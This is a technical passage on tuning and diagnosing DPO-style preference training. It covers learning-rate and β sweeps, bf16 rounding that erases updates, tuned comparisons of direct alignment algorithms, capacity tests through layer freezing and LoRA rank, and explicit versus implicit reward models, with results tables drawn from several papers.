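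Adam doesn't cancel β's effect on the margin, because that effect changes the relative weight of pairs. Suppose training has moved one pair 40 nats in the right direction and another 5 nats in the wrong direction. At β = 0.1, their update weights are 0.018 and 0.62, so the misfitted pair counts about 35 times as much. At β = 0.01, the weights are 0.40 and 0.51, so the optimiser still gives substantial weight to a pair the model has already learned. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model, as does a higher learning rate or a longer run.

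If the gradients of all the pairs shrank by the same factor, Adam would cancel that too, after a delay. The earlier estimate of how much longer a pair with a large handicap takes to flip holds for plain gradient descent. Under Adam, the slowdown depends on the gradients of the other pairs in the batch.

### Updates lost to rounding

Lowering the learning rate in a sweep normally makes each step smaller, but low-precision weights may stop changing at all. In the earlier example, rounding erased an update of 0.0000005 to a bfloat16 (bf16) weight near 0.02. Even 2,000 such updates in the same direction leave the weight unchanged, because it is rounded after each one. In the 32-bit format fp32, values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart, so the same updates would add up to 0.001, about eight times the gap between neighbouring bf16 values. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*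 (2025) explains that training programs typically keep an fp32 master copy of the weights for this reason, even when they compute in bf16.

Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, inspected 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot-control models. Nine had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 without an fp32 master copy. Singh then trained each of two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, with and without the copy, and measured how often they completed a set of simulated tasks.

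| Model and learning rate | Success without copy | Success with copy | Final loss without copy | Final loss with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴ | 59.3% | 69.5% | about 0.3 | 0.26 |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 89.0% | 97.7% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The loss fell in all of these runs, so the loss curve did not show the problem. Someone who saw only the runs without the copy might conclude that the models were too small for the tasks. The size of the effect depends on the test, since letting SmolVLA re-plan more often cut the gap at 10⁻⁴ from 10.2 points to 4.2.

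Without a higher-precision copy of the weights, at least 79% of the bf16 updates disappeared at every check Singh made. With the copy, at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's weights stayed the same in a step. These models learned from demonstrations, not preference pairs, but DPO often uses even lower learning rates. By Singh's rounding rule, an update of 5 × 10⁻⁷ can't change any bf16 weight larger than about 0.00024. His check is easy to repeat, since it only requires saving the weights, taking one optimiser step and counting how many stored values are unchanged.

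Rounding can also distort a sweep by making higher learning rates look better than they are. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the best learning rate dropped to the level found with fp32 weights under stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average update is correct. An experimenter who tunes in bf16 and later switches to fp32 should therefore repeat the sweep.

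Even with a master copy, rounding can still affect reinforcement learning, because a separate program often generates the model's training responses from a bf16 copy of the weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* found that at a learning rate near 10⁻⁶, only 0.4 to 0.5% of the weights in that copy changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy generating the responses was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser.

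### Tuning before comparing methods

Poor settings can make one training objective look much worse than another. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight direct alignment methods before comparing them. Four (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, with separate loss terms that push the chosen score up and the rejected score down.

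For each method, the team tried at least six values of β and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged 500 of its summaries. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, two benchmarks with language-model judges. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

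The table gives win rates in per cent for the Llama models. The UltraFeedback columns use AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for response length.

| Method | Type | 3B, summaries: best | 3B, UltraFeedback: best | 8B, UltraFeedback: best | 8B: mean of top three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
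| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

Many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported for one method over another disappeared. ASFT shows how much tuning can matter. Its original loss has no β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log-odds of a response, log[p/(1−p)], with β = 1 giving the original loss. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, which implies a win rate of about 44% before tuning. The gap between ASFT and a tuned DPO would therefore have been about 47 points at β = 1, but was only four points after ASFT was tuned.

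The order of training stages also had a large effect. ORPO normally combines fine-tuning on good answers with preference training in a single stage. In another comparison, on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 14.8% with the single stage and 24.1% when fine-tuning was done first and the preference loss was applied afterwards. DPO scored 23.4%. Someone comparing only the original recipes could have mistaken the effect of combining the stages for a limit of the ORPO loss.

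One difference remained after tuning. On the 8B model, pairwise methods beat pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points, although the gap was at most small on the 3B model. Every pairwise method also had a higher mean over its top three settings than any pointwise method, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the gap. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, no other favours one group this strongly. The order among the pairwise methods is less certain, because ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest mean over its top three settings.

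The sweep may also have covered too narrow a range of learning rates. The team tried more than one rate for 31 combinations of method and Llama or Mistral setup, and in 22 of them the best rate was at one end of the range tested. For DPO on the 8B model, the best rate was 10⁻⁶, the highest tested. The team skipped 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because performance had fallen as the rate dropped from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. That trend is also a reason to try rates above 10⁻⁶, which might have changed some of the scores.

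DPO's best β varied from 0.05 for summaries to 0.003 for the 8B model on UltraFeedback. The common default of 0.1 was tested but was never best for DPO in the Llama and Mistral experiments. For each method, win rate depended on the learning rate divided by β in much the same way on the 3B and 8B models. That fits the gradient analysis, since raising the learning rate or lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model.

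### Win rate and distance from the reference model

How far the model should move has to be found by experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss that becomes zero once the margin reaches a fixed size. They tried seven values of β for each method and kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

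As β fell, the models moved further from the reference model, and win rate rose and then declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d)

fitted the results well, with constants a and b estimated from the data. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support a hump-shaped curve more than this particular formula. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and SLiC, and it ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. Comparing the methods at one value of β would therefore mix the effect of the loss with the effect of distance.

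Runs that moved far from the reference model often reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. With about 92,000 pairs and batches of 128, a quarter of an epoch is 180 updates, only 30 after the learning rate had finished warming up. The model had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain the drop. A developer who evaluated only the final model could easily have blamed the result on limited capacity, although the same run had produced a better model earlier.

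Training statistics wouldn't have identified the better checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC, and training loss was no more useful. For IPO, reward accuracy and win rate correlated weakly across all the models, but only because larger models did better on both.

They attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains responses outside the preference pairs, as in the earlier three-response example from Azar and colleagues. To see where the probability goes, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference in an artificial task where they could list every possible response. Much of the probability moved to responses outside the data, and the amounts varied noticeably between runs.

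### Recent sweeps

Results on models newer than Pythia also depend heavily on hyperparameters. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO on five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on a grid of at least three learning rates and three values of β, and added learning rates where more seemed necessary. Training and evaluation took about 11,800 GPU-hours.

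On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the fine-tuned starting model, but the worst settings scored below that model. An experimenter who did only one untuned run could wrongly conclude that DPO harms the model.

The best setting also depended on the test. Scores on chat benchmarks with a language-model judge were highest at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, while scores on a group of fixed tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following were highest at 2 × 10⁻⁶, both with β = 0.01. Held-out loss was a poor guide to either. On a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst, the setting with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests. Losses at different β aren't comparable,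 so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates by loss within each β. The correlation between these rankings and overall performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

Smaller sweeps show less sensitivity, but some were unlikely to detect it. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* varied the learning rate at β = 0.2 for a paraphrase-detection task, then varied β at the best learning rate. The differences were modest, and β = 0.2 performed best. But the first sweep had already tuned the learning rate for β = 0.2. If performance depends mainly on the learning rate divided by β, the second sweep will tend to favour 0.2 even if another combination is better. The best learning rate was also the lowest one tested, so a lower rate might have done better.

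That paper attributes the worse results at larger β to overly aggressive updates. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, attributes excessive forgetting of earlier abilities to a small β. The forgetting explanation is more plausible under an Adam-type optimiser, because Adam cancels most of β's effect on step size, but a small β still lets the model drift further.

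The legal model's benchmark accuracy was 70.1% at β = 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05 and higher still at 0.1. Training for one epoch gave 69.8%, and three epochs gave the best result. A fourth epoch lowered validation accuracy by half a point, which the paper describes as marginal overfitting. But the sweep used only one seed, and the final model varied by 0.6 points across three random seeds, so the drop could easily be chance.

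### Designing and reading a sweep

Because learning rate and β interact, a sweep should test every combination of the two, with successive values of each differing by a factor of about two or three. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the sweep should extend in that direction until performance drops on both sides of the best value.

If the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, checkpoints saved during one long run can replace separate shorter runs. This doesn't work with a decaying schedule, because a checkpoint halfway through a long run hasn't had the small final steps of a completed short run. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a suitable design, with three learning rates, budgets of one or two epochs and a constant rate after the first 20 updates. Stopping weak settings early can also save computing time. Mahadik and colleagues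 found that 20 to 30% of a run gave useful information about the final ranking of settings. However, the Pythia results are a reason to keep some slow settings running, since a setting that leads at 25% may already be at its peak.

It helps to plot training loss, held-out loss and win rate separately for each checkpoint, because they can move in different directions. If another learning rate gives a lower training loss at the same β, the original run had an optimisation failure by definition. If training loss falls while held-out loss rises, estimation error is growing. If both losses fall while win rate drops, as in Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, the remedy is to stop earlier or change the objective.

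Runs at different β can be compared by using each checkpoint's log-probabilities to recalculate its loss at the same β. For example, a pair that has moved 60 nats in the right direction has a loss of 0.44 at β = 0.01 and 0.002 at β = 0.1. If a checkpoint trained at β = 0.01 has a lower average loss at β = 0.1 than the run trained at β = 0.1, then the β = 0.1 run missed a better setting of the weights, even though that setting was found by training on a different loss. The β = 0.01 checkpoint can also have the higher loss of the two, because pairs that moved in the wrong direction add more loss at the higher β.

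The setting with the highest win rate may have come out ahead by chance. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points. If 24 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still appear about 6 points above average. The experimenter should therefore rerun the best settings and the original one with several random seeds and compare them on prompts that were not used to choose the best.

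A comparison at equal KL divergence shows whether a setting does more than change how far the model moves from the reference model. One can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log ratio of its probability to the reference model's. Suppose a model trained with a new loss wins 66% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 25 nats, and one trained with DPO wins 60% at 10 nats. If DPO with a smaller β also reaches 66% at 25 nats, the new loss has shown no advantage at that distance.

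A gain that passes these checks shows that the same model could have done better in the earlier run. If the gain came from changing the learning rate or training length at the same β, the earlier run was badly optimised or stopped at the wrong time. If it came from changing β, the earlier objective may have been the problem, except when each pair has only one label. In that case, every positive β has an optimum that ranks all the training pairs correctly, so the gain must come from the path training took or from where it stopped.

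If no setting in the grid improves on the others, the evidence is weaker. The model may have reached its capacity limit, but all the runs share the same pairs, form of loss, reference model and optimiser, and any of these could be limiting performance instead. The runs may also share a software fault, such as the missing fp32 copy in Singh's experiments.

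## Varying model size and the number of trainable parameters

If no setting in a sweep lowers the training loss, the model itself may be too small. An experimenter can test this by varying capacity, which can mean either repeating the run with a larger pretrained model or keeping the same model and changing how many of its weights are trained.

A larger pretrained model has learned more from its training text, so changing the model size also changes the reference model. A pair that the small reference model misranks by 50 nats might be misranked by only 10 in the large one, which makes the ranking far easier to correct. Larger networks are also often easier to optimise. A better result with a larger model could therefore come from its extra weights, its different reference model or easier optimisation.

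Freezing some of one model's weights keeps the reference model and the DPO loss the same. It also produces nested policy classes. Any policy that a model can reach with its last ten layers trainable, it can also reach with its last 20 trainable, because the extra layers can stay at their starting values. The lowest reachable training loss therefore can't rise as more weights become trainable. If the measured loss rises, the run with more trainable weights has an optimisation failure. This inference doesn't apply to two separately pretrained models, because their policy classes aren't nested. Freezing still affects optimisation, because it removes routes to a good solution and can change the best learning rate, so each setting needs its own learning-rate sweep.

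### Freezing layers in GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues used freezing to test their predictions about weak policies and weak reward models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot answers. An existing reward model of the same size served as the oracle, whose scores counted as the true reward. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

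They trained all the weights of the strong policy and froze the first half of the weak policy's transformer blocks. The strong reward model was the oracle itself. To make the weak one, they replaced the fine-tuned model's output layer with one that gives a single score, and trained only that layer and the last block on the dataset's safety comparisons.

| Reward model | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
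| Strong | Strong | Two-stage training gains a clear advantage as the scale of the rewards rises from 0.4 to 4 |
| Strong | Weak | Two-stage training beats online DPO |
| Weak | Strong | Online DPO beats two-stage training |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO beats two-stage training |

The second and third rows match the theory's predictions. The last row is a weaker test, because the theory allows either method to win when both models are weak.

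Other differences between the runs could also produce these results. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks of about 20 million weights each, so the half-frozen weak policy still had more than 350 million trainable weights for 10,000 training prompts. Shi and colleagues assumed that this policy couldn't represent the optimal one, but they could have tested this. They used the oracle's exact preference probabilities as labels in these runs, so the lowest possible loss on any fixed set of pairs is known. If the weak policy stayed above that loss however long it trained on the set, while the full policy reached it, the case for a capacity limit would be much stronger.

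The weak reward model differed from the oracle in more than capacity. It learned from about 9,000 comparisons, whereas online DPO received the oracle's probabilities for every new pair. If the comparisons kept the dataset's own labels, the weak reward model also learned a slightly different definition of safety. A fully trainable reward model trained on the same comparisons would show how much of the loss came from freezing parameters.

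The first row of the table shows that two-stage training can do better even when nothing is frozen. Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a regression on pairs sampled from the current policy, whose loss is

[ (true reward gap) − (implicit reward gap) ]².

In two-stage training, the regression's gradient with respect to the implicit gap is proportional to the remaining error. DPO's gradient is the difference between the true preference probability and the one the model implies, and these probabilities flatten out when the gaps are large. The regression's gradient is about eight times as large as DPO's when the true gap is 0.4 and the implicit gap is 0.2, and about 40 times as large when the gaps are 4 and 2. Adam cancels any constant factor between the two gradients, but DPO still gives large-gap pairs relatively little weight. Two-stage training can therefore outperform DPO because it approaches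 the optimum faster.

The useful measurement is therefore how much the lead grows when half the blocks are frozen and the reward scale is held fixed. Shi and colleagues used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for all these runs and say they didn't tune the settings extensively. The results are consistent with the theory but don't distinguish a weak policy from a badly tuned one.

### Three sizes of Pythia

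In the Pythia experiments from the last section, Rafailov and colleagues compared models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same text in the same order, so the sizes don't differ in pretraining data, although a larger model still learns more from that text.

The two larger models did much better than the smallest. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this decline and, with IPO, showed little or none.

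A capacity limit is one possible reason. If a small network has fewer features to work with, an update to one response will change many others and may shift probability to bad answers. But the small model also started from a worse reference model, and all three sizes used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

Rafailov and colleagues also examined how far the models relied on length. For responses that each model wrote to held-out prompts, they fitted

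log[p(response)/q(response)] = γ × length + error,

and recorded R², the share of the variation that length explains. R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two. It was also higher at every size when training kept the model close to its reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or from a tight KL budget, leans on simple features such as length.

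The two kinds of limit are different, though, because a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a tight KL budget can represent complicated preferences, but the objective penalises it for moving far enough to express them. R² is also hard to interpret here because, as with the earlier VPN pair, lowering every token's log-probability by the same amount reduces the total more for longer responses. If training did only that, length would explain all the variation, even if the model had learned nothing about which lengths people prefer. Fitting the same regression to one model trained with different numbers of frozen layers would be a better test of the capacity explanation.

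### Task difficulty and the choice of loss

Model size can also change which training method looks best. After tuning eight methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses clearly beat pointwise ones on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Llama 3.2 3B. Low scores on the smaller model don't fully explain this, because the gap was also proportionally smaller there. On AlpacaEval 2, the pointwise methods' average gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 8% smaller than the pairwise methods' at 3 billion parameters and 29% smaller at 8 billion.

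The pattern was similar in mathematics. With Qwen 2.5 models at 7 billion parameters, the pairwise methods beat the pointwise methods by an average of 0.8 percentage points, though some pointwise methods scored above the weakest pairwise one. At 14 billion, the average lead was 1.5 points and every pairwise method beat every pointwise one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the choice of loss matters most at intermediate difficulty. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves a pairwise loss unchanged at 0.127, but reduces the simplest pointwise loss, −log σ(chosen score) − log σ(−rejected score), from 1.36 to 0.63. Training with the pointwise loss therefore pushes the model to adjust the average score for each prompt, which does not change the ranking.

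On their account, this adjustment uses capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to make the adjustment and still rank the responses in each pair. On a very hard task, it has too little to make the adjustment at all. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, the pointwise methods use some of their capacity to adjust average scores, which leaves them less for difficult pairs than the pairwise methods have.

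They tested the idea with a small network that takes a prompt value and the quality score of one response and returns a single score. Each of the 2,000 examples had two responses, and the one with the higher quality score nearly always won. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to both quality scores whenever the prompt value was below 0.5. They varied the hidden layer from one to eight units, picked the best of seven learning rates for each configuration, and averaged the results over 1,000 seeds.

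Without the added bias, all the losses gave the same accuracy at every width. With it, their accuracies overlapped at one hidden unit, differed more clearly at three, and converged above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias from the network's scores, as the hypothesis predicts.

But width isn't a clean measure of capacity here, because a network with one hidden unit can already rank every pair correctly. The unit only has to pass on the quality score plus a constant that keeps it active. Any ranking errors at that width under the pairwise losses must therefore come from training, for example because the unit starts out inactive and never receives a gradient.

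The pointwise losses need more units, because the network also has to subtract 0.9 on one side of 0.5. Two units can form a steep step and a third can carry the quality score, so three are enough for a close approximation. Yet the gap between the two kinds of loss was clearer at three units than at one, which suggests that finding the right weights was at least part of the difficulty.

The language-model results are also weaker because Gorbatovski and colleagues have no independent measure of difficulty. They infer that a task is intermediate in difficulty partly because the methods differ on it. They could test their explanation by freezing a growing share of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters and checking whether the pairwise advantage shrinks to what they saw at 3 billion parameters.

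### Separating too little data from too small a model

A small model and a small dataset can both limit performance, so an experimenter who varies only one may blame the wrong cause. Varying both in a grid helps avoid this mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an early example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used GPT-3 models at OpenAI. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on subsets of those comparisons.

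With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass this threshold, although the paper notes that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. Above the threshold, all sizes improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster.

Small datasets also mean fewer updates, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton added a control. Training for four passes instead of one didn't change the true reward achievable with the model, but one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially, so the gain came from the extra comparisons rather than the extra updates.

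They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model. The larger policy's answers were better before this training and improved less during it. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward was nearly the same, so enlarging the policy did little to offset the reward model's errors.

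In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with current models. They trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used each trained model for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For each reward model, they recorded the largest gain in true reward at any N up to 8,192.

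Their theory gives an upper limit on that gain:

gain ≤ s √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2fM) } ).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution. The best of m random draws from that distribution exceeds the mean by roughly s√(2 log m), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward model, so the limit applies even to a reward model that makes perfect use of its data.

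A curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant fitted the gains well at all three model sizes. With noiseless labels and best-of-N sampling, R² was 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 from the smallest model to the largest. For the smallest model, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well.

This slow growth is easy to mistake for a capacity limit. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by less than 3%, so an experimenter should expect almost no improvement even if the model has not reached its capacity. R² describes the shape of each curve, not its height, so it doesn't show how much the larger models gained over the smaller ones.

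Aouad and colleagues made one pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update, so training took one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Part of the improvement could therefore come from longer training. The four-pass control from 2022 ruled this out for the older models, and repeating it with Qwen3 would take little compute. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, so their results only concern limits on the reward model.

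| What happens in the grid | Most likely limit |
|---|---|
| More passes over the same data improve the results | Training length |
| More data helps every size, and a larger model adds little | Data |
| The small model stops gaining from data while the large one continues | Model size, if the small model has its own tuned recipe |
| Neither more data nor a larger model helps | Labels, objective or KL budget |

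### The rank of an adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives finer control over the number of trainable weights than freezing whole layers. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + (a/r) × B × A.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The constant a sets the scale of the update. Updating all of W would change 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 and a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192.

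Rank limits how many independent directions the update can use. A rank-1 adapter changes the matrix's output along one line, and only the size and sign of the change depend on the input. If two prompts need changes in unrelated directions, rank 1 can't provide both in that matrix, but rank 2 can. A higher-rank adapter can represent every policy that a lower-rank one can, because it can set its extra directions to zero. The adapter's B matrix normally starts at zero, so a DPO run begins with the same policy at every rank.

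Low-rank adapters can still have many trainable weights if they are applied to every matrix. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, rank-1 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices have 2.6 million trainable weights, or about 40 for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs. That may well be enough to memorise the labels, so an experimenter who wants to limit capacity may have to put the adapter in a single matrix.

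The learning rate needs retuning at each rank. Adam's first step changes every entry of B by about the learning rate. For a single training example, all r directions then push the output the same way, so the change in output is roughly proportional to r times the multiplier a/r. If a is held constant, the rank cancels. But if a recipe sets a to twice the rank, as some do, the first step changes the output about 16 times as much at rank 64 as at rank 4. A sweep over ranks at one learning rate would then also vary the step size. Even when a is constant, the rank cancels only at the start of training.

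### What a capacity limit would look like

The clearest sign of a capacity limit is a training loss that stops falling at a level set by the number of trainable weights, whatever the learning rate, optimiser or number of updates. In an invented example, an experimenter puts an adapter in one matrix and trains it on 64,000 pairs with random labels, one pair per prompt. The table gives the lowest training loss across the learning rates tried.

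| Rank | 2,000 updates | 8,000 updates | 32,000 updates | 128,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

After 2,000 updates, the higher ranks already look better, but all three runs are still improving, so their order is weak evidence about capacity. By 128,000 updates, ranks 1 and 4 have levelled off at different values. Contradictory labels can't explain these plateaus, because rank 16 gets far below both on the same pairs. Halving the number of pairs should lower the two plateaus, since the same weights have fewer labels to fit.

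The published size comparisons above mostly report win rates, true reward or accuracy on new examples. These measures can improve with size because the larger model generalises better, even if the smaller one fits every training pair. Training loss avoids that problem, but a larger pretrained model may reach a lower loss only because it is easier to train.

Even at a stable plateau, every run could be stuck. The experimenter can test this by starting the small adapter from a better position. In the example, this means taking the product B × A from the trained rank-16 adapter, using singular value decomposition to keep its four strongest directions, and continuing training at rank 4. If the loss falls below 0.53, the rank-4 plateau was an optimisation failure. If this start and several others all end at 0.53, a capacity limit is the best remaining explanation.

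## Training an explicit reward model on the same backbone

When a policy's training loss levels off, the labels may be the reason, since no model can learn a rule from arbitrary choices. An experimenter can check by giving the same network an easier task. The probe keeps the preference pairs, the loss and the backbone, which is the part of the network that computes the hidden state. It replaces the output matrix, which turns the hidden state into scores for the next token, with a linear layer that gives the whole response an explicit reward:

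r = u · h(prompt, response).

h is the hidden state after the last token of the response, and u is a vector of trainable weights with the same length as h. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, u has 4,096 weights and replaces an output matrix that has about 525 million. If the explicit reward model does better, extra weights can't be the reason.

### Frozen and trained backbones

With a frozen backbone, the probe tests what the hidden states already contain. The experimenter computes the hidden states once, subtracts h(rejected) from h(chosen) for each pair, and fits the weight vector u to the differences. This is logistic regression, which has a convex loss, so a converged run has reached the lowest loss available. If that loss is high, no weighted sum of the hidden state's components reproduces the preferences, and a different optimiser won't help.

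A low training loss is less informative, because 4,096 weights can fit any labels, including random ones, on up to 4,096 pairs if the difference vectors are linearly independent. Testing a frozen probe therefore requires held-out pairs, or far more training pairs than weights.

Training the backbone as well tests whether the network can learn a distinction that its hidden states don't yet contain. This version can get stuck or memorise labels, so it needs its own learning-rate sweep and held-out pairs.

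| Explicit reward model | Implicit reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Can't fit the training pairs | Can't fit them either | Contradictory labels, a bug or too few updates |
| Fits the training pairs but is near chance on new ones | Same | Noisy labels or too few pairs |
| Does well on new pairs only if the backbone is trained | Does well only with enough trainable layers | The network has to learn the distinction first |
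| Does well on new pairs | Can't fit the training pairs | The policy is badly optimised or can't express the ranking |
| Does well on new pairs | Fits the training pairs but does worse on new ones | The implicit reward generalises less well |

If the reward model ranks new pairs correctly, the labels carry a learnable signal and the backbone can encode it. The policy may still be unable to express the same ranking through its token probabilities, which is harder. Even a policy that ranks finished responses correctly may be unable to write a good one.

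### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. They started from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, used three seeds, and measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the explicit model's lead in percentage points.

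| Training set | Gemma 2B: same dataset | Gemma 2B: others | Gemma 7B: same dataset | Gemma 7B: others | Mistral 7B: same dataset | Mistral 7B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.7 | 3.0 | −2.1 | 1.0 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.0 | 4.4 | −3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

On new pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model's lead averages almost exactly zero. On the other datasets, it is ahead in all nine cases. Lin and colleagues report that across five shifted settings, the implicit reward's accuracy drops by 3% on average and by at most 7%. The explicit model did better in both of the settings that isolate one kind of change. In one, the prompts stayed the same but Llama 3 8B wrote the responses. In the other, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles.

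Lin and colleagues also say that the two kinds of model fit the training data about equally well, but they publish accuracies only for held-out pairs. Those accuracies are more useful for judging capacity. A policy that couldn't express the preferences in a dataset should do worse than the explicit reward model on new pairs from that dataset, and on average these policies didn't.

Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately on UltraFeedback. They trained the explicit model for one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and DPO, with β = 0.03, for two passes at 10⁻⁶. Separate tuning is fairer than using one recipe for both methods, but they selected the recipes by accuracy on UltraFeedback itself, and a different DPO recipe might have transferred better to other data.

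The explicit model's lead also depends on the training data. When Gemma 2B was trained on Arena votes, the implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit model on UltraFeedback. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 60.1% against 56.3%. After training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on RewardBench by about six or seven points.

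To test whether better ranking leads to better answers, Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses from Gemma 2B, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one, up from 10.1% after the initial DPO training. The policy had the same architecture throughout, so the two lower win rates were below what a model of this size can reach.

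### Checking without generating

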